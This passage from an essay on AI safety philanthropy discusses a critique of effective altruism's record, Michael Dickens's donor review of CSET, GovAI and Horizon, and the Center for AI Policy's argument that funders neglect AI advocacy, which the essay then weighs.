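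A commenter called elifland raised a different problem under Pablo's repost (2023) of *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. Alexander had argued that the movement's failures were small beside the 200,000 lives it had saved, mostly from malaria. Elifland pointed out that 200,000 lives are about 0.0025 per cent of the world's population, so a project that raised the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points would cancel that benefit, even without counting future people. Elifland thought the AI items could easily have effects of that size, and that several, such as helping to found Anthropic, might have made matters worse. Elifland still thought the movement had probably done more good than harm.

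In the same discussion, Ben West defended Alexander, arguing that he was addressing critics who care about malaria and doubt the danger of AI, so he could fairly argue from their premises. That is a good defence of the essay as an answer to those critics, but the essay does not help a donor who shares the movement's worries. Alexander did not weigh the AI items, which matter most to that donor.

### A small donor's review of the policy groups

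In November 2024, Michael Dickens, an individual donor, reviewed more than 20 organisations to decide where to donate. He judged the main recipients of Open Philanthropy's policy grants harshly.

- He found most of CSET's research irrelevant to the risk of extinction, and thought that a report on how the Pentagon could use AI was probably harmful. He had heard that CSET had great political influence but could find no visible benefit from it.
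- He thought GovAI's policy research was mostly unrelated to extinction too, and gave its reports on unemployment as an example.
- He read six pieces of work by Horizon fellows and judged three of them perhaps slightly useful, one irrelevant and two likely to do harm. He put the chance that the world would be better off without Horizon at 55 per cent.

The review has some obvious gaps. Dickens spent an hour or two on each organisation and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate, which is sensible for a donor with little time but a poor way to judge a think tank. His entry on CSET does not mention the chip controls, its best-known result. Elsewhere in the review he supports restricting exports of computing hardware, so the controls might have counted in CSET's favour. His entry on GovAI leaves out its 2023 paper on regulating frontier models, which is about the kind of danger he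 cares about.

Dickens's existing views also shaped his verdicts. He was 80 per cent confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, and as a rule he avoided groups it had funded. His low opinion of CSET, GovAI and Horizon is therefore not independent evidence against the funder. He built a numerical model in which policy work was about three times as valuable as technical research, but he said he had built it after deciding to support policy. He had no institution to defend, though he disclosed friends at two of the groups he reviewed and acquaintances at several others, including CSET.

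These verdicts reflect a disagreement about strategy. Dickens thought that AI development should slow down or stop, and that the movement already knew enough to ask for laws that would do it. Open Philanthropy had said in 2020 that it often could not tell whether success would help or harm. A donor who is sure which law is needed should pay people to campaign for it and will see research centres as a way of delaying that campaign, while research and training look safer to a donor who isn't sure.

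Dickens counted California's vetoed 2024 bill in favour of the group that drafted it, the Center for AI Safety, while Berger wondered whether the bill had gone too far. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $9 million, so it had not backed only cautious groups.

Other donors have looked at the same grantees and disagreed with Dickens. Founders Pledge, which recommended Horizon, asked fellows about their careers, while Dickens looked at what a few of them had written. Neither measured what the fellows changed inside their offices.

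### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

The Center for AI Policy, one of the groups that Dickens admired, closed the following year. It lobbied Congress to license the most powerful models, and he had called its draft law a welcome change from the vague proposals he had read elsewhere. It wanted $1.6 million for 2025, and Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET totaled more than 60 times that amount.

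After the centre ran out of money, a former staff member argued that funders neglect advocacy. He estimated that direct lobbying received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 per cent, and that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. Research is safer to fund because failure usually means only wasted effort, but in his view that caution makes little sense if transformative AI may be only five years away. He argued that good ideas do not reach Congress by themselves. The centre's director had guessed that an average congressional aide could spare 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

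The 2.5 per cent is a rough estimate. Its author started from published grants, which suggested less than 2 per cent, and raised the figure to allow for unreported donations. He was 90 per cent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 per cent. Open Philanthropy withheld some politically contentious grants from its database, so the published share is almost certainly too low. Some of the imbalance comes from American tax law, because gifts to lobbying groups are not deductible and many foundations cannot make them.

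Even an accurate share would not prove that advocacy needed more money. The centre would also have to show that extra lobbying changes laws. Baumgartner and colleagues found that richer sides won only slightly more often than chance, although the issues they studied usually had plenty of lobbyists already.

The centre's own results are modest but unusually specific. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. In three cases a congressional office accepted their changes to a draft bill, for example to widen the powers of a safety office. An outsider could confirm these edits from the drafts, but they have value only if the bill becomes law, and the former employee did not name one that had. He answered "we don't really know" when asked, in effect, whether the work had mattered.

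He also admitted that the centre had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two members of its founding team early on. Several people who knew the funders told him that the centre had lost support because of these problems, not because the funders disliked advocacy in general. Among the large funders, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it. If those people were right, the centre's closure is weak evidence about whether advocacy in general is short of money.

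Funders also objected that clumsy lobbying can entrench a bad law or make AI a partisan issue, and that every group competes for the same few minutes of an official's time. The former employee accepted the first objection as a reason for high standards. He answered the second by pointing out that Representative Bill Foster had spoken at one of the centre's events and had since attended others on AI safety. But Foster is only one congressman, and he may already have been interested.

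The Secure AI Project, which works on bills in state legislatures, offers a stronger case for advocacy because it co-sponsored the frontier AI law that California adopted in September 2025. It is as unclear whether that law would have passed without the group as it is whether the chip controls would have been adopted without CSET, but an evaluator could at least examine the law's text, drafts and vote. The former employee has an interest here too, since he was urging readers to donate to advocacy groups and planned to give to the Secure AI Project himself.
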